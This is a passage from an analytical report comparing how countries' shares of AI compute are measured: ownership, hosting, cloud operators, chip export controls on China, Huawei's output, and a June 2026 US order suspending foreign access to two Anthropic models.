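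These estimates cover only chips that physically entered China, not those that Chinese companies rent abroad.

### Why arithmetic speed misstates inference capacity

All these shares use H100-equivalents, which compare chips only by arithmetic speed. This works reasonably well for training, but a chip's memory often limits its inference performance.

A model with 70 billion parameters, stored at one byte each, has 70 gigabytes of weights. To write one token for one user, the chip has to read all of them from memory. Nvidia rates the H100's memory at 3.35 terabytes per second, enough to read the weights about 48 times a second, so the user gets at most 48 tokens a second. The arithmetic for those tokens uses about 0.3% of the chip's rated speed.

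A company can use the chip more efficiently by serving many users at once, because the chip then reads the weights once for all of them. With about 300 users, arithmetic becomes the limit for an H100. But the chip also has to store and read each user's conversation. Agents that work through long tasks accumulate a lot of text, so memory remains the limit even with more users.

The H20 shows how much this can matter for a country's share. It is far slower than the H100 at arithmetic, but Nvidia rates its memory at 4 terabytes per second, faster than the H100's. China bought nearly $18 billion worth of H20s before the American government restricted their sale in April 2025, and Epoch AI counts them as 220,000 H100-equivalents. Compared by memory speed, they would count as about 1.8 million. That figure is too high for most purposes, since an H20 reaches its arithmetic limit with about 40 users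 on the same model. But for a service with few users per chip, the standard count understates the capacity of these chips by a factor of eight.

H100-equivalents also don't account for memory size. An H200 counts as one H100-equivalent, although it has 141 gigabytes of memory and the H100 has 80. After loading the 70-gigabyte model, the H200 has 71 gigabytes left for users' conversations, compared with 10 on the H100.

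The earlier comparison of one year's growth, 4.6-fold for agentic inference and 2.6-fold for arithmetic, relies on Epoch AI's Inference Performance Index of November 2026, which takes account of memory and the links between chips as well as arithmetic. If the old stock provided 1 unit of each kind of capacity, the new chips added 3.6 units for inference and 1.6 for arithmetic, so each new H100-equivalent can do about 2.25 times as much agentic inference as an old one. Two countries with equal shares in H100-equivalents could therefore differ by a factor of two in how much agentic inference they can run, if one bought all its chips in the past year and the other bought all its chips earlier.

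No single index can correct this for every use, because training, short answers and long agentic tasks put different demands on the same chip. A country's share therefore depends partly on which use the analyst considers. H100-equivalents remain the better choice for comparing capacity with training demand.

### Stored and retired chips

A running total of sales includes delivered chips that nobody has installed. *WHERE ARE THE CHIPS NOW?* (Crawford, 2026) cites a Reuters report that about 600,000 H200s were in storage in Hong Kong in November 2026 because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports to the mainland. They equal half of the 1.2 million H100-equivalents that China had acquired legally or made by the end of 2025. Even though these chips were not installed, an ownership count would credit them to China if Chinese companies had bought them, and customs records would place them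 in Hong Kong.

Retired chips inflate the world total much less. Epoch AI considers a working life of three to six years likely. Emberson finds in *Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* that the world's stock has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. At that rate, the stock of three years ago is less than 3% of today's, so the total would hardly change even if owners had scrapped every chip more than three years old.

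The effect on a single country's share can be larger. If chips lasted only three years, a country that had bought the same amount of computing power every year for six years would have half the capacity shown by its running total, while the world total would be overstated by a few per cent. The country's share would appear almost twice as large as it was. Countries that have lost access to new chips are the most exposed to this error, because more of their recorded chips are old.

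## Who owns, supplies and uses the capacity a country hosts

A country's capacity share counts every AI chip on its soil, whoever owns it. A government that fears losing access also needs to know who could interrupt the service. The host government could, but so could the company running the data centre, that company's home government, or the supplier of replacement chips.

### Territory, cloud provider and chip maker

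*AI Compute Sovereignty* (Hawkins, Lehdonvirta and Wu, 2025) separates three levels of control over AI compute: how much a country has on its territory, the nationality of the companies that own the data centres, and the nationality of the companies whose chips are inside. It uses the method of the 2023 Oxford census of cloud regions but extends it to nine providers, which together have about 70% of the world market. ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty* lists them as Amazon, Google and Microsoft from the United States, Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent from China, and Exoscale, Hetzner and OVHcloud from Europe.

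The new census found 225 cloud regions, 132 of which have AI chips. The table compares the locations of those 132 regions, from ITPro, with their operators, from The Decoder's *African and South American countries are almost entirely excluded*.

| | AI cloud regions on its territory | AI cloud regions its companies run |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 26 (20%) | 87 (66%) |
| China | 22 (17%) | 39 (30%) |
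| European Union (second column: all of Europe) | 27 (20%) | 6 (5%) |
| Rest of the world | 57 (43%) | 0 |

The EU hosts 27 AI regions, slightly more than the United States. But European providers run only six AI regions worldwide, so foreign companies must run at least 21 of those in the EU. American and Chinese companies together run at least 78 of the 84 regions outside the United States and China.

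The number of countries that pass falls sharply from one level to the next. At the first level, 33 countries have AI chips on their territory, and 24 of them have chips suitable for training. Brazil is the only country in South America that passes, and South Africa the only one in Africa. At the second level, a country needs data centres on its territory that belong to a domestic provider. Hawkins and colleagues find that only the United States, China and "a handful of European countries" have them. That handful is at most six, so no more than eight countries pass.

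At the third level, chip supply, only the United States and China have AI chips from domestic suppliers, according to Voronoi's *The World's AI Compute Hubs*. American companies supply over 95% of the total. The United States would do poorly at a fourth level, manufacturing, because Taiwan makes nearly all the chips that American companies supply.

The drop at the second level comes partly from the choice of providers. The nine include no company from Japan, India or the Gulf, so those countries could not pass. Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that smaller local providers may add meaningful capacity in their home markets. The study also counts each region once, whatever its size, as the earlier census did. It is therefore good evidence about the large public clouds, where most customers rent, but weaker on all the AI chips in a country.

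### Who runs data centres outside the United States

The nationality of a data centre's operator matters because international law lets more than one state claim authority over the same site. A state can regulate what happens within its borders (the territorial principle) and what its citizens and companies do abroad (the nationality principle). Norway can regulate the machines at Øvrebø because they are in Norway, and the United States can regulate their owner, CoreWeave, because it is American. Both the United States and China have laws that require their companies to hand over data wherever they store it.

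In *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?*, Richardson, Yi and colleagues (2025) estimated how often the nationality principle gives a foreign government such a claim. In mid-2024 they asked Perplexity, an AI search tool, whether each of 193 countries had any "sovereign compute projects", including partnerships with large companies. When it gave no clear answer, they searched Google and industry databases. They took no data from the AI-written summaries and reviewed every entry by hand. They found 775 existing and planned projects in 123 countries, with a recorded value of $360 billion.

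In this study, an operator either runs the data centre or provides cloud services from it. A company that supplies only money or hardware does not count as an operator.

| Operator | Share of projects | Share of investment | Share of AI projects | Share of AI investment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| American | 18% | 48% | 27% | 56% |
| Chinese, in China or abroad | 8% | 5% | 6% | 0% |
| Domestic, outside China | 10% | 11% | 16% | 19% |
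| From another foreign country | 12% | 0% | 1% | 0% |
| Not identified | 53% | 36% | 48% | 25% |

If hardware suppliers, funders and owners count as well, American companies took part in 27% of projects and 68% of investment. For AI projects alone, the figures were 41% and 93%. Every AI project that disclosed its GPUs used American designs.

Richardson and colleagues conclude that foreign companies operate about 53% of the investment. That figure adds the whole Chinese row to the American row, but most of the Chinese investment is in China, where Chinese companies are domestic. If only Chinese companies' projects abroad, which make up 1% of the total, are counted as foreign-operated, the foreign share is 49% and the domestic share is 15%.

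The unidentified 36% leaves much more room for error. American companies' share would be 84% if they ran all of it, and 75% if they ran the same proportion of it as of the rest. Many planned projects had not yet named an operator.

Investment is also an imperfect measure of computing power. The recorded value averages about $1.2 billion per American-operated project and $0.3 billion per project for the others. Part of that difference is surely real, since hyperscalers build large sites. But a hyperscaler may also announce several years of spending across a country as one project, while a small local operator may publish no figure and add nothing to the total. The search also covered partnerships with large companies specifically, which may have brought more of those companies into the sample.

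For a world figure, Richardson and colleagues start from an estimate by Synergy Research Group that 54% of computing capacity is in the United States. American law covers that part through territory, and it could reach 48% of the remainder through the operators:

54% + (46% × 48%) = 76%.

The 54% covers data centres of all kinds. For AI compute, trade and production records place 72% in the United States, and American operators account for 56% of AI investment abroad. Applying that 56% to the compute outside the United States would bring the total to 88%. Both totals describe potential legal claims. As Richardson and colleagues stress, a claim becomes control only if the government can enforce it, the company cooperates and no agreement with the host country prevents it.

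*AI supply chain country report* (Liu and Turobov, 2026), a University of Cambridge study, applies the distinction between ownership and location to the whole AI supply chain, not only to cloud regions and data centres. It divides the chain into 137 elements, such as helium, chip design and data-centre capacity, and records which countries take part in each. A country has a headquarters-linked position if one of its companies supplies the element, even from factories abroad. It has a territorial position if the activity takes place within its borders, whoever owns it.

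Swiss companies supply nine elements, but only one is produced or operated in Switzerland. Vietnam hosts four elements, including chip assembly and testing, but a Vietnamese company supplies only one. Liu and Turobov say that neither a supplier's nationality nor an element's location establishes government control. Their counts weight every element equally, so a country's total does not measure how much the rest of the world relies on it.

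The 117 policy documents reviewed cover these elements unevenly. Four elements, including public subsidies and the rules for hosting data, account for about a third of all mentions, while a third of the 137 elements are never mentioned. A government can therefore have a strategy for attracting data centres but none for the materials, packaging and networking equipment they depend on.

### Trade in cloud services

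Customers can use a foreign cloud without any chip crossing their border. The World Bank estimates that the United States supplies 87% of the world's exports of cloud computing and data storage. The estimate comes from companies' annual reports for 2016 to 2021, so it predates most of the AI boom and includes much computing unrelated to AI. The American share held steady over those years, while China's rose from 1% to 6% and Germany's fell from 10% to 6%. All other countries together had about 1%.

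Official statistics undercount trade in cloud services. In World Trade Organization data, American cloud exports were $8.3 billion in 2023, only 4% of the revenue of the three big cloud providers. That implies revenue of about $208 billion. If 30% of it came from customers abroad, a proportion chosen only for illustration, foreign sales would have been $62 billion, more than seven times the official figure. According to the World Bank, the shortfall arises because statistical agencies lack a standard definition of cloud services, companies sell them bundled with other products, and a multinational's dealings with its own subsidiaries may never appear in export records.

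Company accounts avoid some of these problems, but researchers who use them must decide which country made each sale. Stojkoski, Koch and colleagues (2024) had to do this in *Estimating digital product trade through corporate revenue data*, which estimates trade in cloud computing, games, advertising and other digital products for the same six years. They combined the revenues of about 2,500 firms with records of app purchases in 60 countries, and used a statistical model to estimate where each company's customers were.

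They then assigned the sales to countries in two ways. The first method credits all of a company's revenue to the country of its headquarters, while the second credits it to the countries of its subsidiaries, starting with the one nearest the customer. If a Swedish hospital pays the Swedish subsidiary of an American cloud company, the payment counts as an American export under the first method and a domestic Swedish sale under the second. The second method can inflate the exports of countries such as Luxembourg, where companies register subsidiaries for tax reasons.

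The World Bank's chapter does not explain how it assigned revenue to countries. Under either method, the figure measures payments, not where the machines are. If a French company rents American-owned servers in Paris, the payment may add to American exports, while the chips add to France's capacity share. The 87% therefore reflects the nationality of the sellers, much like the second level in the study by Hawkins and colleagues. It does not mean that 87% of the computing that countries buy from abroad takes place in the United States.

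Most recorded trade in cloud services is between rich countries. High-income countries bought about 84% of American cloud exports in 2023, and low-income countries bought almost none. France, Germany and the United Kingdom together imported about as much as all developing countries. European providers are small compared with American ones. OVHcloud, which the World Bank calls the largest European public cloud company, had revenue of about $1 billion in 2024, against $117 billion for Amazon's cloud business.

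Poorer countries can depend on foreign compute even if they import little of it. The Decoder describes two Kenyan start-ups, Qhala and Amini, whose staff work at night because renting capacity overseas is cheaper then. The start-ups depend entirely on foreign machines for that work, but their spending would barely show up in trade data.

### Chips that Chinese companies use abroad

China appears to import very little cloud computing. It accounts for 2% of American cloud exports, or about $170 million of $8.3 billion. The World Bank attributes this low share to the strength of Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent at home. At the earlier illustrative price of $2 per chip-hour, $170 million would rent fewer than 10,000 chips for a year, even if Chinese customers spent all of it on AI.

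The true number is probably much higher, because the official figure excludes chips that Chinese companies rent from Malaysian or Singaporean firms, and may also exclude those they rent from American companies' local subsidiaries. Wing and ChinaTalk, both cited earlier, describe Chinese users renting from Southeast Asian and Western clouds, but neither counts those chips separately.

Chinese companies also run their own data centres outside China. Alibaba, Huawei and Tencent have 39 AI cloud regions between them, and China hosts only 22 from all providers, so at least 17 of the 39 are abroad. Richardson and colleagues found Chinese operators concentrated in parts of Africa and South Asia, including Ghana, Zambia, Senegal and Bangladesh. A Chinese developer could rent from one of these sites without dealing with an American operator, though the chips might still be American.

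For the capacity-to-demand ratio, chips that a Chinese company rents in Malaysia should count towards Malaysia's capacity share and China's demand share. Suppose Chinese developers use the 1.9 million H100-equivalents estimated to be in China and rent a hypothetical 400,000 more in Malaysia. Chips in China then cover 83% of what they use. If an analyst also counts the rented chips as Chinese capacity, coverage rises to 100% and the figures no longer show the reliance on Malaysia.

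Counting by user is still appropriate for some questions. An American official who wants to know how large a model Chinese developers could train should count every chip they can use, including those abroad. But it would be a mistake to use that total as a measure of what China hosts. Malaysia has the opposite problem, since its share of installed capacity would include chips that its own developers could not use. Publishing hosted capacity alongside the part leased to foreigners would solve both problems.

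### Ownership, hosting or alliances

Governments and companies disagree about which kind of control is enough. Some European cloud companies hold that only domestic ownership reduces dependence. In March 2026, 25 of their chief executives called for the EU's planned Cloud and AI Development Act to adopt ownership and "effective control" rules like those of the European Defence Fund, according to the International Center for Law & Economics' *European AI Sovereignty Meets the Silicon Shortage* (2026). Tech Policy Press' *Which AI Sovereignty Are You Buying* describes the act as setting four tiers of sovereignty, with stricter requirements for European ownership and location for more sensitive infrastructure.

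Supporters of this position can point to the nationality principle, under which a foreign operator has to answer to its own government as well as to the host, whatever it promises its customers. The executives also have a commercial interest in these rules, which would keep much larger American competitors out of part of the market, but the legal risk exists regardless.

The strongest evidence against relying on ownership alone concerns chips. Stanford HAI's *The Commercial Landscape of AI Sovereignty Offerings* finds that the "sovereign AI" products Nvidia, Microsoft, Google, Amazon and OpenAI sell to governments and companies increase domestic control over infrastructure, data and the use of models, but often only change the form of dependence on the vendor. Chang (2026), in *Sovereign AI promises independence, but often deepens reliance on US vendors*, describes this as "repackaged" dependence,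 in which countries gain more say over location and jurisdiction but not over the underlying technology. CIO Dive adds that switching to Intel or AMD would be costly for a customer that adopts Nvidia's products. A company could therefore meet every ownership test in Europe and still depend on one supplier for replacement chips.

*The Rise of Sovereign AI* (2026), an index of national AI projects from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), suggests that more countries are trying to build alone. The share of tracked projects with no disclosed foreign partner rose from 31% to 37% after the index's release in April 2026, though some of these projects may have unannounced partners. Yet Nvidia supplies the GPUs for 45% of infrastructure projects, and American companies appear in most of them at nearly every layer, from chips to cloud platforms.

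Domestic ownership changes how quickly a foreign decision takes effect. An American order to an American operator could stop a service immediately, but an American ban on chip sales would leave a domestic owner's existing machines running, perhaps for several years. The country would still fall behind as its share of the world's growing stock of compute shrank. Ownership protects best against a sudden interruption, and gives a government some time to find another supplier.

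Others think hosting data centres gives a country something to bargain with, even when an American company owns them. The host can inspect a site, tax it, set conditions for its electricity supply and require its tenants to follow local law. Lehdonvirta, a co-author of the three-level study, compared countries with AI compute to oil producers, whose control of a critical resource has given them outsized influence in international affairs.

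The comparison with oil is weakest on what the host controls. An oilfield cannot move, and the state often owns it. AI chips lose most of their value within a few years, and their foreign owner decides where to install the next ones. Since production costs differ little between countries, as Lokshin found, a cloud company that distrusts one host can move its future investment elsewhere at modest cost. A government that seized a data centre might keep the machines but discourage companies from building more there. Host governments have the most influence over sites already in operation, especially when electricity and permits are hard to get in other countries.

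A host country's legal authority can also conflict with that of the operator's home country. If the US government ordered CoreWeave to cut off a customer at Øvrebø and the Norwegian government ordered it to keep serving that customer, the company would have to disobey one of them. Its choice would probably depend on which government could harm it more, and CoreWeave has its headquarters and much of its business in the United States.

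The third position is to accept dependence, but on friendly countries where possible. Brookings (2026) calls this "managed interdependence". A government would map its dependence at each layer of AI, spread its purchases among suppliers and allies, and insist on technical standards that make it easier to move work between providers. The aim is to reduce risk while keeping the benefits of open markets. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) treats compute as a shared problem for democracies. It considers the US lead in AI clusters fragile because grid capacity, permits and political opposition are slowing construction in the United States. Allies with spare electricity could therefore offer it to the United States in return for reliable access to compute.

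Some countries have agreements with other states that cover access to machines abroad. In 2017 Estonia set up a "data embassy" in Luxembourg, where it keeps backups of critical government data on hardware it owns. A bilateral agreement gives the site the same protections as an ordinary embassy. Monaco followed in 2021. The World Bank notes that such arrangements require trust in the host country, the company that runs the site and that company's home country. Data embassies have so far protected small national databases, and a host might be less willing to give up authority over a site that used as much power as a city.

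Allies may also fail to deliver when compute is scarce. The bottlenecks that give the United States a reason to work with other democracies could also lead it to serve its own developers first. Nor does an alliance guarantee exemption from security measures. *Three administration theories of AI sovereignty*, a commentator's newsletter, describes an American order restricting access to AI models that also affected allied institutions, reportedly including the UK's AI Security Institute. That account concerns models rather than rented chips, but a customer who reaches a model through an American provider depends on that provider's permission.

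Much depends on what each ally could withhold from the other. Norway has sites and electricity that American companies want, so cutting off Norwegian users could put some of those companies' own capacity at risk. A country that only rents compute would need other leverage, perhaps from a part of the supply chain such as Dutch chipmaking machines.

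## What happened when access was restricted

If capacity shares measure dependence, countries with low shares ought to suffer most when a foreign government cuts off their access. There have been few chances to test this. The United States has limited sales of AI chips to China since 2022, and in June 2026 it barred foreigners from two American AI models for less than three weeks. Estimates for a larger shock, such as a war over Taiwan, come only from economists' models.

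### Chip controls on China

The US government has tightened and loosened the chip controls several times. The last three entries in the table rely on McGuire (*China's AI Chip Deficit*) and Crawford, who draws partly on records released by a House committee.

| Date | American policy |
|---|---|
| October 2022 | Bars Chinese companies from buying the leading AI chips |
| October 2023 | Extends the ban to the H800 and A800, which Nvidia had adapted for China |
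| April 2025 | Restricts the H20, Nvidia's next chip for China, then lets sales resume that summer |
| 8 December 2025 | Announces plans to allow sales of the faster H200 |
| December 2025 to May 2026 | Approves 879,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies |
| 19 November 2026 | Requires licences for certain chips and for foreign data centres that supply large amounts of computing to Chinese companies |

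Beijing has let in some of the approved H200s but left most waiting in Hong Kong because, Crawford writes, it does not want to build its AI industry around American hardware. Any recent fall in China's capacity share is therefore partly China's own choice. American policy is also unsettled. In *Recursive Self-Denial* (December 2026), Rhodium Group describes a choice between bargaining over the controls and enforcing them strictly, but considers a middle path more likely.

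A surplus of installed chips does not help a country buy the next generation. The database compiled by Pilz and colleagues gave China about 40% of the world's AI supercomputer performance in early 2022, although they doubted the figure. If China's share of demand was below 40%, an analyst who calculated its capacity-to-demand ratio then would have found a surplus and seen no danger.

The controls slowed China's chip purchases but came nowhere near stopping them. The world's stock of AI compute has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022, or 36-fold in three years. Even if China had held 40% of the stock at the end of 2022, that would have been only about 220,000 H100-equivalents, or 1.1% of the world's 20 million at the end of 2025. China had about 1.9 million by then, including smuggled chips, so nearly nine tenths of its compute must have arrived after the controls began. Its capacity grew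 at least eightfold while its share of the world's stock fell to about 9%, or to just over 5% in Epoch AI's count of chips by owner.

The lower share would have misled an analyst in the opposite direction, by suggesting that Chinese developers would fall far behind. RAND's *China's AI Models Are Closing the Gap* (May 2025) instead predicted that Chinese models would probably match American ones that year, although the United States had far more chips and better ones.

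Training a strong model takes a certain amount of computation, regardless of a country's share of the world's chips. China had nearly a hundred times as many chips as it would need to repeat Grok 4's training run in a year. A low share probably limits how many experiments a country's developers can run and how many customers they can serve more than it limits the quality of their best model.

Chinese developers also adapted. According to SemiAnalysis, they serve many users at once on each chip and divide inference between machines that process the prompt and machines that generate the response. In written testimony to a House committee in April 2026, Kyle Chan described a wider effort to get more performance from limited compute. American officials accuse some Chinese companies of training their models on the outputs of American models.

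The controls may still have hurt Chinese developers. SemiAnalysis found that DeepSeek's use of Huawei chips had delayed the training of its next model, and that the company still generated most of its tokens on Western hardware. Any harm from the controls is hard to separate from other handicaps. Chan points out that Chinese developers also have far less capital than their American competitors, and nobody can observe the models they would have built with unrestricted access to chips.

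### What Huawei can replace

China's vulnerability depends on how well its own industry can replace the chips it cannot import. Epoch AI has compared Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips, with Nvidia.

| | Huawei | Nvidia |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in 2025 | 800,000 | 4.5 million |
| Chips in 2026 | 1.5 million | 5.9 million |
| H100-equivalents per chip in 2026 | 0.59 | 3.9 |
| H100-equivalents in 2026 | 880,000 | 23 million |

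Huawei makes about a quarter as many chips as Nvidia, and each does about 15% as much computation, so its total output is less than 4% of Nvidia's. Even at the extremes of Epoch AI's confidence intervals, that share is only 6%. If the 879,000 chips that the US government approved in six months were all H200s, they would provide as much computing power as Huawei's whole output for 2026.

Huawei's sales give a more favourable impression. Tom's Hardware's *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026* (2026) cites a Financial Times report that the company expects its revenue from AI chips to rise from $7.5 billion in 2025 to $12 billion in 2026. But a growing domestic industry can still depend on imports. The main shortage is of high-bandwidth memory, the fast memory that sits beside the processor. Epoch AI's estimate of the 1.5 million chips divides them by the source of their memory:

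- 750,000 use a slower type of memory that a Chinese company can make in quantity.
- 430,000 use foreign memory that Huawei stockpiled or smuggled in earlier.
- 240,000 use Chinese high-bandwidth memory.
- 80,000 use newly smuggled memory.

About a third of the 1.5 million chips depend on foreign memory, although all of them would count as Chinese if chips were counted by maker. Epoch AI expects Huawei to exhaust its stockpile of this memory in 2026. With only Chinese high-bandwidth memory, Huawei's output could stay at about 1% of Nvidia's through 2028.

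How much a company loses by switching from Nvidia's chips to Huawei's depends on what it uses them for. Epoch AI assumes a price of $20,000 for Huawei's best 2026 chip and $40,000 for Nvidia's B300. At those prices, the B300 provides 3.4 times as much 4-bit arithmetic per dollar, but the same memory speed per dollar. A company that runs finished models may therefore lose much less by switching than one that trains them. Huawei's software is also a bigger problem for training. In a separate analysis, Epoch AI describes the software for Chinese chips as unstable and poorly documented, and expects Chinese developers to prefer Western chips for training whenever they can get them.

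Ordinary semiconductors were easier to replace. *The impact of the US-China chip ban on third parties* (Klement, 2026) reports, citing a European Commission study, that American chip exports to China have fallen by 22 to 36% since 2020, while companies in other countries have increased their sales. China's share of the world semiconductor industry rose by 18% between 2017 and 2023. No third country could replace Nvidia's chips in the same way, because the American rules also cover advanced chips made in Taiwan.

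SemiAnalysis notes that China in turn cut off American buyers from rare earth minerals and magnets, and that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick described renewed Nvidia sales as necessary to restart those shipments. China recovered some access to chips through its control of minerals, which is close to Hirschman's influence effect. Neither its capacity share nor its demand share reflects that control.

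### The June 2026 order

The US government restricted models themselves on 12 June 2026. Three days earlier, Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public and Claude Mythos 5, a version with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cybersecurity partners. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) describes an order barring all foreign nationals inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees, from both models. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that a US official confirmed the Commerce Department had sent the order.

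Anthropic could not check its users' nationality in real time, so it disabled both models for everyone, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that the government let some American organisations use Mythos again on 26 June and lifted the controls on 30 June, and that Anthropic restored access on 1 July, 19 days after the order. Miller's *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026) also reports the lifting of the controls.

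The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards and used the model to find software flaws. Anthropic replied that weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could find the same flaws. Fortune (2026) suggested that the order may have had less to do with foreign users than with Anthropic, which President Trump had attacked before. If so, the episode is poor evidence of how readily Washington would cut off allies in a dispute with them, but it shows that allies have little protection when Washington acts for other reasons.

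Britain asked for an exemption and was told there was "zero chance" of one, according to The Next Web's *Brussels held talks with Washington over Anthropic access after Fable 5 ban* (2026). The European Commission negotiated with the White House because Anthropic could not lawfully restore access by itself. Henna Virkkunen, the EU commissioner for technology, said Europe was "not a security risk", according to The Star's *EU tech chief says Europe 'not a security risk'* (2026). *What Export Controls on Anthropic’s Most Advanced Models Mean for Europe* (Shamir, 2026) lists France's Gabriel Attal and the Netherlands' Geert Wilders among the politicians who then called for European control over AI.

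### Why more chips would not have restored access

AI World's *Where is European AI compute heading?* (2026) treats the order as a reason for Europe to depend less on foreign compute. It adds that Europe's planned capacity would grow 15-fold by 2031 but its share would stay at about 5%, because American capacity is on course to grow as fast.

A larger share of installed capacity would not have preserved a country's access in June. Running a model requires its weights as well as chips, and Anthropic does not publish the weights of Fable 5. The order also applied to people rather than places, so Anthropic would have had to refuse French users even if it had run Fable 5 on machines in Paris. The law firm Greenberg Traurig warns that such controls can cover automated requests from a company's own software, so a business could breach them without any employee using the model. American users lost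 access too, although their country hosts most of the world's AI compute.

With enough chips, Europe could have run open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for anyone to use. It could also have trained a replacement, but not quickly. One of the planned gigafactories, running at 40% of its rated speed, would need about ten weeks to match the computation used to train Grok 4. If experiments needed nine times as much computation as that training run, the whole project would take about two years. More compute could help a European developer build a competing model over several years. The Decoder reports that European experts disagree about the remedy, and lists the lack of large data centres and power generation among the obstacles.

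The cost of the interruption is unknown. Because customers had used Fable 5 for only three days, few businesses could have come to rely on it. Customers also still had Anthropic's older models and those of its competitors. A ban on a model that hospitals or banks had used for a year would be more disruptive.

Hosted services create another kind of dependence. The French AI and Digital Council, which advises the French government, calls the June order a "kill switch" that had previously been only a threat. It considers a large or lasting cut-off of office software or cloud hosting unlikely, but notes that Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 after an American executive order, leaving customers unable to open PDF documents. Those customers presumably still had working computers, whereas a customer renting an AI cluster would lose the machines too and could recover only by finding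 another host that the order did not cover.

### A model of semiconductor shocks

Since cut-offs are rare, economists also simulate them. Daniel Carey of Epoch AI estimated in October 2026 that China is 2.7 times as exposed to disruptions in semiconductor supply as the United States. His study uses input-output tables to trace chips and covers two scenarios, a shock to supply from Taiwan and a break in trade (decoupling).

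An input-output table shows what industries buy from one another, with a row for each selling industry and a column for each buying industry. International tables list the same industry separately for each country. Dividing each purchase by the buyer's total output gives the value of that input in a dollar of the buyer's product.

Suppose a carmaker spends 1 cent of each dollar of output on chips and 20 cents on electronics, and the electronics maker spends 30 cents of each dollar on chips. The carmaker's exposure is 1 + (0.20 × 30) = 7 cents, although its own purchases of chips come to only 1 cent. To follow every chain of suppliers, economists add up a series:

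total inputs needed = I + A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹.

A is the table of inputs needed to make each product, and I stands for the final product itself. A also represents the first round of purchases, A² represents what those suppliers buy, and so on. *Hidden Exposure* (Baldwin, Freeman and Theodorakopoulos, 2023) used such tables to show that the United States relies on foreign suppliers, especially Chinese ones, much more than ordinary trade data suggest.

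The results depend heavily on how easily buyers can replace a missing input. If half the carmaker's chips disappear, a calculation that counts only their value gives a loss of 3.5 cents per dollar of cars. But if every car needs its full set of chips, production falls by half. Standard input-output analysis assumes that each product always needs the same inputs in the same proportions, which suits the first months of a shortage better than later years, when companies redesign products and find new suppliers. The tables also describe trade in a past year, before any crisis changed it.

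As with shares of chip ownership, an error that affects both countries equally cancels out of the 2.7 ratio, but an error about how fast one of them adapts does not. China has had four years of practice at adapting. The ratio also doesn't give the size of the loss. China could lose 2.7% of some quantity where the United States lost 1%, or 27% where the United States lost 10%.

A halt in Taiwan would deprive both countries of supplies, whereas American chip companies would lose their Chinese customers in a decoupling. A measure of inputs leaves out those lost sales. ITIF (2025), an American technology think tank, estimates that competitors would take about $76 billion in sales from American companies in the first year after a complete break with China. American companies could then cut spending on semiconductor research by about 24%, or $14 billion.

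For a war over Taiwan, Insurance Journal (2026) published estimates of the first-year loss of GDP.

| Economy | Loss of GDP |
|---|---|
| South Korea | 23% |
| Japan | 14.7% |
| China | 11% |
| European Union | 10.9% |
| India | 8% |
| United States | 6.6% |
| United Kingdom | 6.1% |

China's estimated loss is about 1.7 times the American one. The gap is smaller than in Epoch AI's study, but the two estimates measure different things, since a war would disrupt much more than chip supplies. Capacity shares would not predict these losses well. Britain hosts far less AI compute than the United States but has a slightly smaller estimated loss, and China and the EU have almost equal losses although China hosts more compute.

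Epoch AI's figure of 2.7 also covers all semiconductors, including those in cars and phones. China assembles much of the world's electronics, so it would probably be more exposed than the United States even if neither country used any AI.

### What a fair test would need

To isolate the effect of a capacity share, an analyst would need at least two countries that had different shares, were otherwise similar, and lost the same foreign supply at the same time. The chip controls applied mainly to one very large country. That country also had smuggled chips and rented machines abroad, and its own government limited imports. The June order affected countries with very different capacity shares, but it cut off access to the same two models in all of them and did not affect their chips.

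The November 2026 rule on foreign data centres could provide better evidence about hosted compute, because it restricts the machines that Chinese companies rent abroad without removing any from China. Crawford cites a Reuters report that the new limits could delay some Chinese models and lengthen the time between major updates. If developers that rent heavily abroad fall behind those that own chips in China, domestic capacity will have made a measurable difference. Beijing could spoil the comparison by releasing the H200s in Hong Kong, which would give the developers that rent abroad a replacement within months.

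## China, Europe, India and the United States under each measure

Estimates of China's share of world computing capacity range from about 5% to 22%, mostly because some analysts count the AI chips that a country's companies own, some count the AI chips on its territory, and others count data centres of every kind. Europe's share also varies with the measure. The scenario project Europe 2031 puts Europe's share of AI compute at 5%, while the consultancy Roland Berger puts its share of all data-centre capacity at 13%, according to Data Centre Review's *Europe’s share of global data centre capacity set to fall by 2030*.

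### The capacity estimates side by side

A dash means that the source gives no figure for that place. EMEA stands for Europe, the Middle East and Africa.

| Source | What it counts | Date and unit | What it leaves out or mixes in | US | China | Europe | India |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | AI chips, by nationality of the owner | End of 2025, H100-equivalents | Leaves out smuggled chips and chips rented abroad | at least 74% | just over 5% | – | – |
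| Epoch AI | AI chips that arrived or were made in the country | Since 2022, AI compute | Leaves out chips that trade records miss | 72% | about 10% | – | – |
| Epoch AI | AI chips in known clusters | May 2025, 16-bit operations per second | Leaves out 80–90% of the world's AI compute | 74.5% | 14.1% | EU 4.8% | below 1.4% |
| Li, quoting Wu Hequan | "Computing capacity" | September 2026, unit not given | Probably mixes in ordinary computing | 46% | 21% | – | – |
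| Everlyn and colleagues | All data centres | End of 2026, gigawatts | Mixes in ordinary computing | 50% | 22% | EMEA 13% | – |
| Data Centre Review | All data centres | 2026, installed capacity | Mixes in ordinary computing | – | – | Europe 13% | – |
| Sen; ICRA | All data centres | 2025, gigawatts | Mixes in ordinary computing | – | – | – | 1%; 3% |

India's share is given only as "below 1.4%" because Epoch AI names just the five largest holders in its cluster data, and the smallest of them, Japan, has 1.4%. Epoch AI warns that any country's share in that row could be off by five percentage points or more.

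### From 5% to 22% for China

Chinese companies owned just over 5% of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025. Adding the median estimate of smuggled chips raises China's share to about 9%, close to the customs-based estimate of about 10%.

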